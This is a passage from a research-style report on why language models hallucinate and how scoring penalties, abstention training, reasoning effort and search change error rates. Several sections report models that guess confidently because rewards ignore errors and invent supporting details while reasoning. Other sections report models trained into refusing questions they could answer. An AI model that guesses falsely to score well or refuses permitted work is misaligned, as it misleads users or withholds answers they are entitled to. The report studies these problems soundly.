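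Kalai and colleagues reply in the preprint that a model without hallucinations would be easy to build. It could combine a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never state a falsehood. Xu and colleagues had already agreed that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but they maintain that one which answers any question outside its training data "will hallucinate in some formal world". The calculator does answer new sums, but it could be wrong only in a world where arithmetic works differently.

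The database and calculator would make a very poor chatbot, which points to a more serious obstacle than diagonalisation. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on a trade-off between validity and breadth. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce many valid ones. Zero hallucination is possible, but a model that achieves it may leave many questions unanswered that it could have got right.

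### Errors that arise while the model writes

None of these arguments depends on a model producing text one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues consider this no more important, statistically, than the fact that people speak one word at a time. Any set of probabilities for whole texts implies probabilities for the next word, so a system that generated entire paragraphs at once would be subject to the same bound if it learned from the same text. They add that a particular design can still introduce its own errors.

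Their preprint lists several such errors from earlier research. Chatbots commonly pick each token partly at random, so a model that gives the right next token a probability of 90% can still write a wrong one. In pretraining, a model always continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Once it has written something false, it may invent support for it. Chakrabarti's finding that false claims tend to follow false claims in long answers is an example.

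Yeom, Sok and colleagues studied Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. According to The Brief's *Why bigger language models hallucinate when they know the answer* (2026), they found that larger models often hallucinate even though they hold the correct answer internally, because training them to follow instructions spreads that answer's probability over several phrasings. For example, a model asked who founded a museum might give probabilities of 20% each to "Sir Hans Sloane", "Hans Sloane" and "Sloane", and 25% to someone else. Sloane's total is 60%, but a program that picks the single most likely reply will choose the other name.

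The study links this problem to increasing size, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models usually make fewer false statements. Both can be true if larger models lack fewer facts, so that errors about facts they do hold make up a larger share of their remaining errors. Calderon and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested but could not reliably recall many of them. Such errors don't fit either side of the argument neatly, because a model that already holds a fact doesn't need more parameters to store it and shouldn't abstain from answering.

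### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly on what should happen when a developer changes only a model's size or only its training.

| If the main cause is | Larger model, same training | Same size, training that rewards caution |
|---|---|---|
| Too little scale | Wrong answers fall towards zero | Fewer wrong answers, but many correct ones lost as well |
| Rewards for guessing | More correct answers, but as much guessing on the rest | Far fewer wrong answers, with few correct ones lost |
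| A limit on all computable models | Some errors always remain | Some errors always remain |
| Faults in writing the answer | More of the remaining errors concern facts the model holds | Little change in those errors unless the training also improves recall |

The claim in the third row doesn't predict how many errors remain, so no benchmark result could be evidence against it, and it doesn't help in choosing which model to buy. Shrimpton predicts in a post on arrowtsx.dev that continued growth will often make models worse, but comparisons within model families give this little support.

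DeepSeek's V4 models are a fair test of changing size alone. When they lacked the answer, the larger model guessed almost as often as the smaller one, as predicted in the second row. This doesn't refute the case for scale, because the larger model's accuracy was still only about 43%, and nobody expects errors to vanish at that level.

The right-hand column depends on whether a model can tell what it knows. If it can't, abstaining more often will remove correct and incorrect answers in equal proportion. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions. If its predecessor, o4-mini, had declined that many at random, it would have kept only about 12 of its 24 correct answers per 100 questions, whereas the newer model gave 22. This only suggests that the newer model is better at telling what it knows, because OpenAI doesn't disclose either model's size and the newer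 one may have known more to begin with. DeepSeek kept the model's size constant when it retrained V4 Flash, and the retraining removed about 7 wrong answers in every 100 without lowering accuracy.

Neither change in training increased the number of correct answers, and the case for scale remains strong on that measure. A better experiment would train several sizes of one model on the same text, each with and without a reward for abstaining. If the larger models gained more from the reward, that would suggest that the ability to identify questions a model can't answer reliably also improves with size. The effects of scale and the training objective would then be harder to separate than advocates of either explanation assume.

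## Can a model be trained to guess less without being made larger?

Yes, reinforcement learning that penalises errors has cut wrong answers by about a quarter in a model with 70 billion parameters and by more than half in several smaller ones, usually with little loss of correct answers. Controlling how much a model abstains is harder, because the same kind of training can teach it to refuse questions it could have answered, and caution learned on one subject may not suit another.

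### The penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess costs nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means:

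p > L / (1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, every guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% sure. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model would answer only when at least 99% sure.

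C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input. Kalai and colleagues extend it by stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might explain that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. This lets the same model guess in a quiz and abstain when an error would be serious, instead of applying one level of caution to everything.

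### Asking twice and comparing the answers

Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of scoring on four leading models with the SimpleQA questions. They used a simple way to reduce errors that needs no training. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. These are the results as percentages of all questions, with the wrong-answer shares calculated from the published scores:

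| | Correct, single answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 correct ones per 100 questions. Of the answers the model still gave, 75% were right, up from 53% without the check. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most correct answers for each error avoided, about one for every two errors. The check lowered all four models' accuracy, meaning the share of all questions answered correctly, so a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

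The method takes three model calls per question instead of one. The third call only compares two answers, so the cost may not triple, but it will rise considerably. The comparison also can't detect an error that the model makes in both answers.

Stating the penalty adds only one sentence to the input. The next table shows net scores on the same questions, with and without a prompt that sets the threshold at 50%.

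| | Single answer, penalty not stated | Single answer, penalty stated | Check, penalty not stated | Check, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

One sentence in the prompt helped Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as the check, which took two extra calls. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained much more from the check. When the prompt set a high-stakes threshold of 75% or 90%, the models abstained more, but without the check all four still answered so many questions wrongly that their scores were negative, worse than if they had refused every question.

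With an open rubric, the check no longer hurts a model's accuracy score. When the prompt specified no penalty for errors, accuracy was one or two percentage points higher with two answers than with one, partly because the model picked the better answer when the two disagreed instead of abstaining. A developer could therefore use a second answer without losing points, whether or not errors are penalized, provided the prompt states which rule applies.

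### How many good answers does caution cost?

Training models to abstain may make them refuse questions they could have answered. An open rubric can measure this, because a prompt can tell a cautious model to guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and its less cautious predecessor, o4-mini.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
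| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guessed, their accuracy was within two points, so they appear to have about the same amount of knowledge. GPT-5-mini's much lower share of wrong answers under the ordinary prompt therefore comes almost entirely from abstaining. Per 100 questions, abstaining removed about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones. The model kept 16 of its 22 correct answers, about twice as many as if it had abstained at random, so it can identify to a useful degree which answers are likely to be wrong.

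Claude Opus 4.5 missed more correct answers by declining questions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so it could correctly answer roughly a quarter of the questions it normally declined. Declining them still makes sense if a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, but guessing is better if wrong answers aren't penalized.

### Changes between releases

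One of the clearest drops in guessing came between two versions of Google's Gemini. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for 3.1 Pro. The newer model's accuracy was 53%, compared with the 54% that *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives for the older one. Google charged the same price per token for both, and 3.1 Pro used only about 2% more tokens across the evaluator's whole set of tests.

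Two other developers made similar changes at about the same time. The table uses the slightly different figures that Jackson and colleagues listed in March 2026, and the wrong-answer shares are calculated from those figures. The GPT models ran at their high reasoning setting.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 55% | 91% → 50% | 40% → 22% |
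| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 41% → 38% | 82% → 51% | 49% → 32% |
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | 29% → 27% | 90% → 34% | 64% → 25% |

In each case, the newer model gave at least 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and lost no more than 3 correct ones. These comparisons suggest that training can reduce guessing, but they aren't controlled tests. Google and OpenAI don't say what they changed, and they may have changed the models' sizes. An unchanged price is consistent with an unchanged size but doesn't prove it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved at coding and physics, so its tendency to guess wasn't the only thing that changed.

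A reduction in guessing does not always last. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 44% and a hallucination rate of 80%, or about 45 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is close to GPT-5's figure. The higher reasoning setting may account for part of the reversal.

### Bacteria that do not exist

Small models can be very good at declining to answer. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models how much they knew about each of 200 made-up bacterial names. Some names were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", while others combined a real genus with an invented species, such as "*Mycobacterium ferrum*". The researchers told the models to reply "NA" if a name was not a recognised species.

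OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, the smallest and cheapest model in the GPT-5 family, rejected 99.5% of the names. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% and Grok 4 rejected 96%, while Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters rejected only 8%. The gap between gpt-5-nano and GPT-5 is four names out of 200, too few to rank one above the other, but gpt-5-nano's score does show that a model doesn't need to be large to do well on this task.

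Gpt-5-nano's result partly reflects a general tendency to abstain, since it also replied "NA" to about twice as many real species as most models did. This tendency did not extend to all subjects. On AA-Omniscience, at its high reasoning setting, the model answered 18% of questions correctly and 46% wrongly. Rejecting an unfamiliar name when the prompt offers that option is easier than detecting an error in a partly learned date.

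Telling a model that it may abstain does not always stop it from guessing. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters accepted 98% of the invented names when the prompt did not mention "NA" for unknown species and 97.5% when it did. A longer prompt with detailed criteria for each level of knowledge reduced that to 74%. Such a model has to learn to abstain through training.

### Training with a penalty for errors

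The most direct evidence comes from experiments that trained the same model with different rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, the model produces several replies to each question, and the algorithm makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Abstaining therefore becomes more likely when every attempted answer is wrong, and less likely when most are right. Under a right-or-wrong reward, abstentions and errors score the same, so the model never learns to prefer abstaining.

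The choice of reward had a large effect on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. These are averages over four sets of factual questions, answered from memory:

| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32% | 53% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% |
| Reward with a penalty for errors | 31% | 21% |

The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy by 5 points and wrong answers by 10, because the model stopped abstaining altogether. This result supports the argument about incentives more directly than leaderboards do, since only the reward differed between runs of the same model on the same training questions. Compared with training for accuracy alone, the penalty resulted in about 6 fewer correct answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

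Wei and colleagues also trained models of several sizes. The results below are for the Qwen2.5 family on CRAG, the set of factual questions used in training. Here the models could read retrieved documents, so the test measures more than recall.

| Parameters | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45% → 38% | 45% → 16% |
| 7 billion | 49% → 50% | 38% → 17% |
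| 32 billion | 56% → 58% | 27% → 18% |

Before training, the larger models made far fewer errors. Afterwards, all three models answered between 16% and 18% of the questions wrongly, but the larger ones answered more questions correctly. The trained 3-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than the untrained model more than ten times its size, though it also answered many fewer questions correctly. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid false statements could therefore save money with a small, well-trained model, but one who also wants most questions answered would still have to pay for a larger model.

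Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters gained less. On the four question sets, again with documents, its share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 21% while its accuracy stayed at 51%. GPT-5 answered about 65% correctly and 28% wrongly on the same sets.

### Training that goes too far

A penalty can also teach a model to refuse nearly everything. Suppose a developer wants answers only above 90% confidence, so a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that answers every question and is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points per question. Refusing every question would raise its average to zero, and that is easier to learn than which questions are safe to answer.

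Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically how a model can get stuck abstaining. If one general tendency to answer affects all questions, losing points on hard questions also makes the model answer fewer easy ones. As answers become rare, so does feedback about which answers would earn points. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, but its effect weakens by the same factor as the feedback. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress.

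The proof covers a simplified model, but Che and colleagues saw the same thing in real ones. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed, then began to recover. Wei's models did not collapse with a penalty of 1, so the outcome depends on the set-up. The grader also matters. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with simple rules instead of a language model, the trained model got 3.6% of questions wrong and practically none right.

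Caution can also spread to subjects where the model doesn't need it. R-Tuning, an older method, fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. After this training on CRAG, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of school-level maths problems in one test set, and its accuracy on the set fell from 83% to 2%. When the same model was trained instead with the reward of 1, 0 and −1, it kept its accuracy, at 85%, and made slightly fewer errors than before.

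Other findings on transfer are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier research in which abstention taught by fine-tuning carried over poorly between subjects and could weaken with later fine-tuning. *Abstain-R1* (2026), however, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning refused more unanswerable questions, even on some subjects outside its training. A company that adapts a cautious model to its own documents should retest it afterwards with both questions it can answer and questions it can't.

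### Setting the threshold after training

A hospital and a quiz app need different thresholds for abstaining, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. It also isn't clear that this training would work. Wei and colleagues raised the share of abstentions from 15% to 34% by changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also describes this reward as an effective way to control abstention. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the reward on three models and three question sets in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, the share of questions answered changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine cases.

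In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on open rubrics, where the prompt sets the threshold for answering. The threshold varied from question to question, but the model largely ignored it and refused too often, even when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty.

They had more success when the model answered every question and stated its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1. The reward was 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

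2pc − c²

This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right. Software can then withhold any answer whose reported confidence is below a threshold the user chooses. Che and colleagues recommend the same approach, because a model that always answers can't get stuck refusing.

This skill seems to transfer better than a fixed habit of abstaining. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on maths, yet on SimpleQA its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. Estimating whether an answer is right apparently takes fewer parameters than knowing the facts.

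A developer can also leave the model's training alone and estimate its confidence separately. Zhang and colleagues trained models purely for accuracy, then used a small classifier to predict from each model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. They compared this with models trained to abstain using Wei's method, at the same share of questions answered, because a model can always make fewer errors by answering less. Among the answers given, the error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average with the classifier. The whole advantage came from one of the three models, so the two approaches are roughly level on errors, but only the classifier has an adjustable threshold. It adds very little computing per query. However, customers who use a closed model over the internet can't read its internal activity and would have to compare several answers instead.

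Someone still has to choose the threshold, and Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state one. Many users may also prefer an answer to an abstention. WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations with chatbots, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors can score 5 or 6, so "I don't know" can score lower than a partly false answer. A hedged guess could give users an answer and warn them that it may be wrong, but some readers ignore such warnings, and withholding the answer is safer for them. An application could abstain by default and offer a guess on request, as GPT-5-mini did when the prompt asked for one.

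## Does longer reasoning make a model more accurate about facts?

A little reasoning often helps a model recall facts, but longer reasoning usually adds few correct answers and, in many models, adds wrong ones. In one comparison, GPT-5 answered 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly without reasoning and 41% after an average of 477 reasoning tokens. With more than eight times as many tokens, its accuracy rose little and its share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points.

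### How reasoning recovers a stored fact

Without reasoning, a model goes straight from the question to the answer. Reasoning tokens give it more computation before it answers, and let it write down related facts, compare candidate answers or conclude that the answer is uncertain. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can run with reasoning on or off, to separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the content of the reasoning.

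One experiment tested the effect of computation alone by replacing the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on 1,000 SimpleQA questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Ordinary reasoning averaged 27.9%, so most of the gain in single-answer accuracy was possible with meaningless filler. The benefit increased with the length of the filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

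The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers checked whether any of up to 100 attempts was right. For example, the model named the wrong tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. With reasoning off, it also answered correctly when given the related facts from its list, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length.

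Reasoning helps much more with facts that a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues studied Wikipedia facts that models could not reliably recall immediately. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of these facts if the model had stored them, but only 5% to 20% if it apparently had not. The 5% to 20% may include inferences from other facts, good guesses and stored facts that the storage test missed.

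Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express this limit mathematically. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers and the model's parameters hold I bits of information about the right one. However long the model reasons, its chance of failing to give the right answer is:

failure ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, its information I is zero and the number of possible answers m is 365, so the bound implies that it will be wrong at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since the true figure is 99.7%. Longer reasoning can't supply the missing fact, because every reasoning token comes from the same parameters. The result doesn't cover facts that a model can work out from other facts.

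### From no reasoning to a little

Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with reasoning off and on, using 800 SimpleQA questions and no web search. Their "hallucination ratio" is the share of wrong answers. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ran at their lowest setting above "minimal". The abstention figures below are what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average reasoning tokens |
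|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 477 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 296 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 534 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 618 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 469 |

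GPT-5 improved on both measures. Qwen3-8B recalled no more facts, but it abstained far more often and gave 47 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Reasoning can evidently help a model abstain when it can't supply the fact.

With more reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 became more willing to answer, but their additional answers were wrong more often than right. Gemini's net score fell from about −17 to −26, although its accuracy nearly doubled. Claude's result is harder to attribute to reasoning alone, because the prompt used with reasoning on also included an instruction to use the whole token budget.

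### From a little reasoning to a lot

Zhao and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models, and accuracy barely changed for most of them. When o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold, its accuracy stayed almost the same on each of three question sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smaller budget had cut their reasoning short. They gained nothing more at 2,048 tokens.

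Models often gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, by 12 points for o3-mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5's share rose by 9 points, back to about 24%. That was roughly the same as without reasoning, though GPT-5 still answered about twice as many questions correctly as it had without reasoning.

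These changes came mainly from changes in how often the models answered. Gpt-oss-20b made new errors at high effort, 95% of them on questions it had declined at low effort. Grok 3 mini made 4.4 fewer errors per 100 questions at high effort, but 93% of the errors it avoided became abstentions, not correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leads to something like confirmation bias. In one case, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. They also report that the final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the high-effort reasoning is eight times as long, the wrong answer first appears after about three times as many tokens. The model then uses many more tokens repeating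 it.

Spending the tokens on separate attempts was safer than spending them on longer reasoning. A majority vote over 15 independent attempts cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers by 8 percentage points and o3-mini's by about 5. Accuracy hardly changed, and most of the avoided errors again became abstentions. The vote used about 15 times the tokens of one attempt, so it is an expensive way to replace wrong answers with abstentions.

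Current models show similarly small gains at the top of the range. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis reports 68% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1 at its "max" setting and 67% at "xhigh". Claude Opus 5.5 ranks third for accuracy at "xhigh", with 66%, so "max" can't have made it more accurate. But its net score was higher at "max", which implies about two fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The extra effort seems to have made this model slightly more careful.

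Reasoning effort also makes little difference when the facts are in the prompt. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests whether models make false statements about a small world described to them. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 4.8% with reasoning off, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 7.2% with no reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, and from 20% to 27% on questions about cause and effect. *MemoReason* (2026) asks questions that require reasoning over a supplied text. On texts about real subjects, GPT-OSS-20B scored 90.8% at low effort, 94.3% at medium, and 92.7% at high.

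### Why o3 guessed more than o1

The best-known reversal is OpenAI's o3, which gave twice as many wrong answers as o1 on PersonQA. It also gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA, though the increase was smaller. According to OpenAI's system card, o1 answered 47% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 44% wrongly, while o3 answered 49% correctly and 51% wrongly. To the nearest percentage point, o3 therefore attempted every question. For every 100 questions, it attempted 9 more than o1 and gave 2 more correct answers and 7 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor results partly to its smaller size, but for o3 it said only that the model makes more claims overall and that the cause needed more research.

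Neil Chowdhury, a former OpenAI employee at the nonprofit lab Transluce, suggested that the reinforcement learning used for these models may amplify problems that ordinary post-training usually reduces, TechSpot reported. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) attributes the problem to training that rewards only the final answer. When correct answers are rare, such training produces an erratic learning signal, the need to keep exploring adds randomness, and the model can settle into a poor strategy that small changes don't improve. The proposed remedy is to reward factual accuracy at each step of the reasoning.

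Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, blame incomplete training. They compared reasoning models with the models they were built from, or the nearest available version, on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an older and easier set of trivia questions. These are three of their twelve comparisons:

| How the developer added reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
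|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning only | Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek's distilled version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three trained with only reinforcement learning did worse in five of their six results, and average accuracy fell for all five trained with only fine-tuning. One of the models trained with only reinforcement learning repeated the same flawed reasoning in 18% of its wrong SimpleQA answers, and in 5% its answer contradicted its reasoning. These faults don't explain most of its errors.

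The study has other weaknesses. It compares released models that differ in more than their training stages, and it reports accuracy without separating wrong answers from abstentions. Yao and colleagues also claim that a probe of the models' internal activity shows a loss of information about uncertainty, but nine of the probe's scores are identical to the same models' TriviaQA accuracy, which suggests a mix-up. The explanation also fits o3 poorly, because o3's accuracy went up. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of complete training as still debated.

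The reward itself seems a likelier cause. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models with different rewards, including one that could answer school maths problems or reply "I don't know". In every run where an attempt earned more reward on average than the alternative, the model was still making attempts at the end. When abstaining earns nothing, an attempt always earns more on average.

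They also found that behaviour rewarded on one kind of item can spread to another. When the reward for finding bugs was three times the break-even level, two coding models labelled about half of correct programs as buggy. By the same process, a model trained on maths and code, where a failed attempt carries no penalty, could learn to attempt every factual question too. That would produce o3's pattern of slightly more correct answers and many more wrong ones. Nobody has published the experiment on o3 that would confirm this.

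The length of a model's reasoning is a comparatively poor explanation of its factual accuracy. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about terms and entities that don't exist, reasoning models invented more than other models, but GPT-OSS-20B invented less at medium effort than at low. This second result is tentative because some of the model's longer attempts ran out of tokens. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can improve models' recall of stored facts when it targets recall. In the same paper, just telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its scores by about 1 point on two trivia sets, which suggests that training on maths had not taught it to reason well about facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also improve recall in models that answer without written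 reasoning.

### When the reasoning contains a false statement

Recalling related facts helps only if they are true. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning against the web. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the facts were true and 26% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answer. The gap was much smaller, but didn't disappear, when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

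Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. That is a modest gain for a method that needs a web search for each fact, even though one search might find the answer directly.

*PHRBench* (2026) tests the effect of a false statement directly by placing one in the prompt. It has 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, each paired with one truthful context and several false ones, for a total of 4,820 test items. The false contexts contradict a scientific rule, misstate a condition of the problem or mix in outdated theory. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with false context than with truthful context. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, 16.9 points, from 61.6% to 44.7%. It ranked first with truthful context but sixth with false context.

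Larger models lost more points within each family, though they also had more to lose:

| | Accuracy with truthful context | Points lost with false context | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 24.6% | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.2% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 58.2% | 10.8 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.2% | 2.3 | 7% |
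| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 48.4% | 7.5 | 15% |

The larger model is more easily misled in the Qwen3 and Llama families, but not really in the Qwen2.5 family, where the proportional loss is about the same at both sizes. Larger models also corrected the false statement more often, but recovery was rare at any size.

These results don't show what happens over thousands of reasoning tokens. GPT-5.2's replies averaged about 45 tokens, and the researchers, not the models, wrote the false statements. The comparison also has no version without added context, so some of the difference may come from the true statement helping rather than the false one hurting. Checking prompts for mistakes is important because a stronger model can't be relied on to catch them.

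### Questions that benefit from reasoning

Longer reasoning raises accuracy most on questions that combine several facts. An example from FRAMES, a set of 824 such questions, is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model may have learned both dates and still fail to connect them in a single step. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES rose from 15% without reasoning to 65% with an average of 675 reasoning tokens, while its wrong answers rose only from 10% to 15%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, which did not improve on SimpleQA, rose from 8% to 17% on FRAMES.

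Among single facts, reasoning helps most with those a model has stored but can't easily recall. In Calderon and colleagues' study, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for the least-read Wikipedia pages and by 11 for the most-read. Reasoning also helps with questions that reverse the order in which a text presents a fact. For example, a model may recall that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when given the club. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

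For factual questions answered from memory, low or medium effort is therefore usually the best choice, and a buyer should check the rate of wrong answers as well as accuracy before paying for more. Higher effort helps more when the model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about obscure, interlinked facts. Without a search tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its rate of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its rate of wrong answers from 17% to 8%.

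## Can web search replace a larger model?

For short questions with one clear answer, web search can more than make up for a weaker model. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-4o with search answered 90% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, while GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest chat model at its release, answered 62.5% correctly without search. Search helps less when an answer has to explain what a particular source contains. On the paper's own, much harder test, the best model with search still had a hallucination rate of 30%.

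### What can go wrong at each step

When a model searches, most of the facts it needs arrive as text in its input. It no longer has to recall them, but it has to find the right text and stay faithful to it. Each step can add its own kind of error:

1. **Query.** The model decides to search and writes a query. It may not realise that it needs to search, or it may search for the wrong thing.
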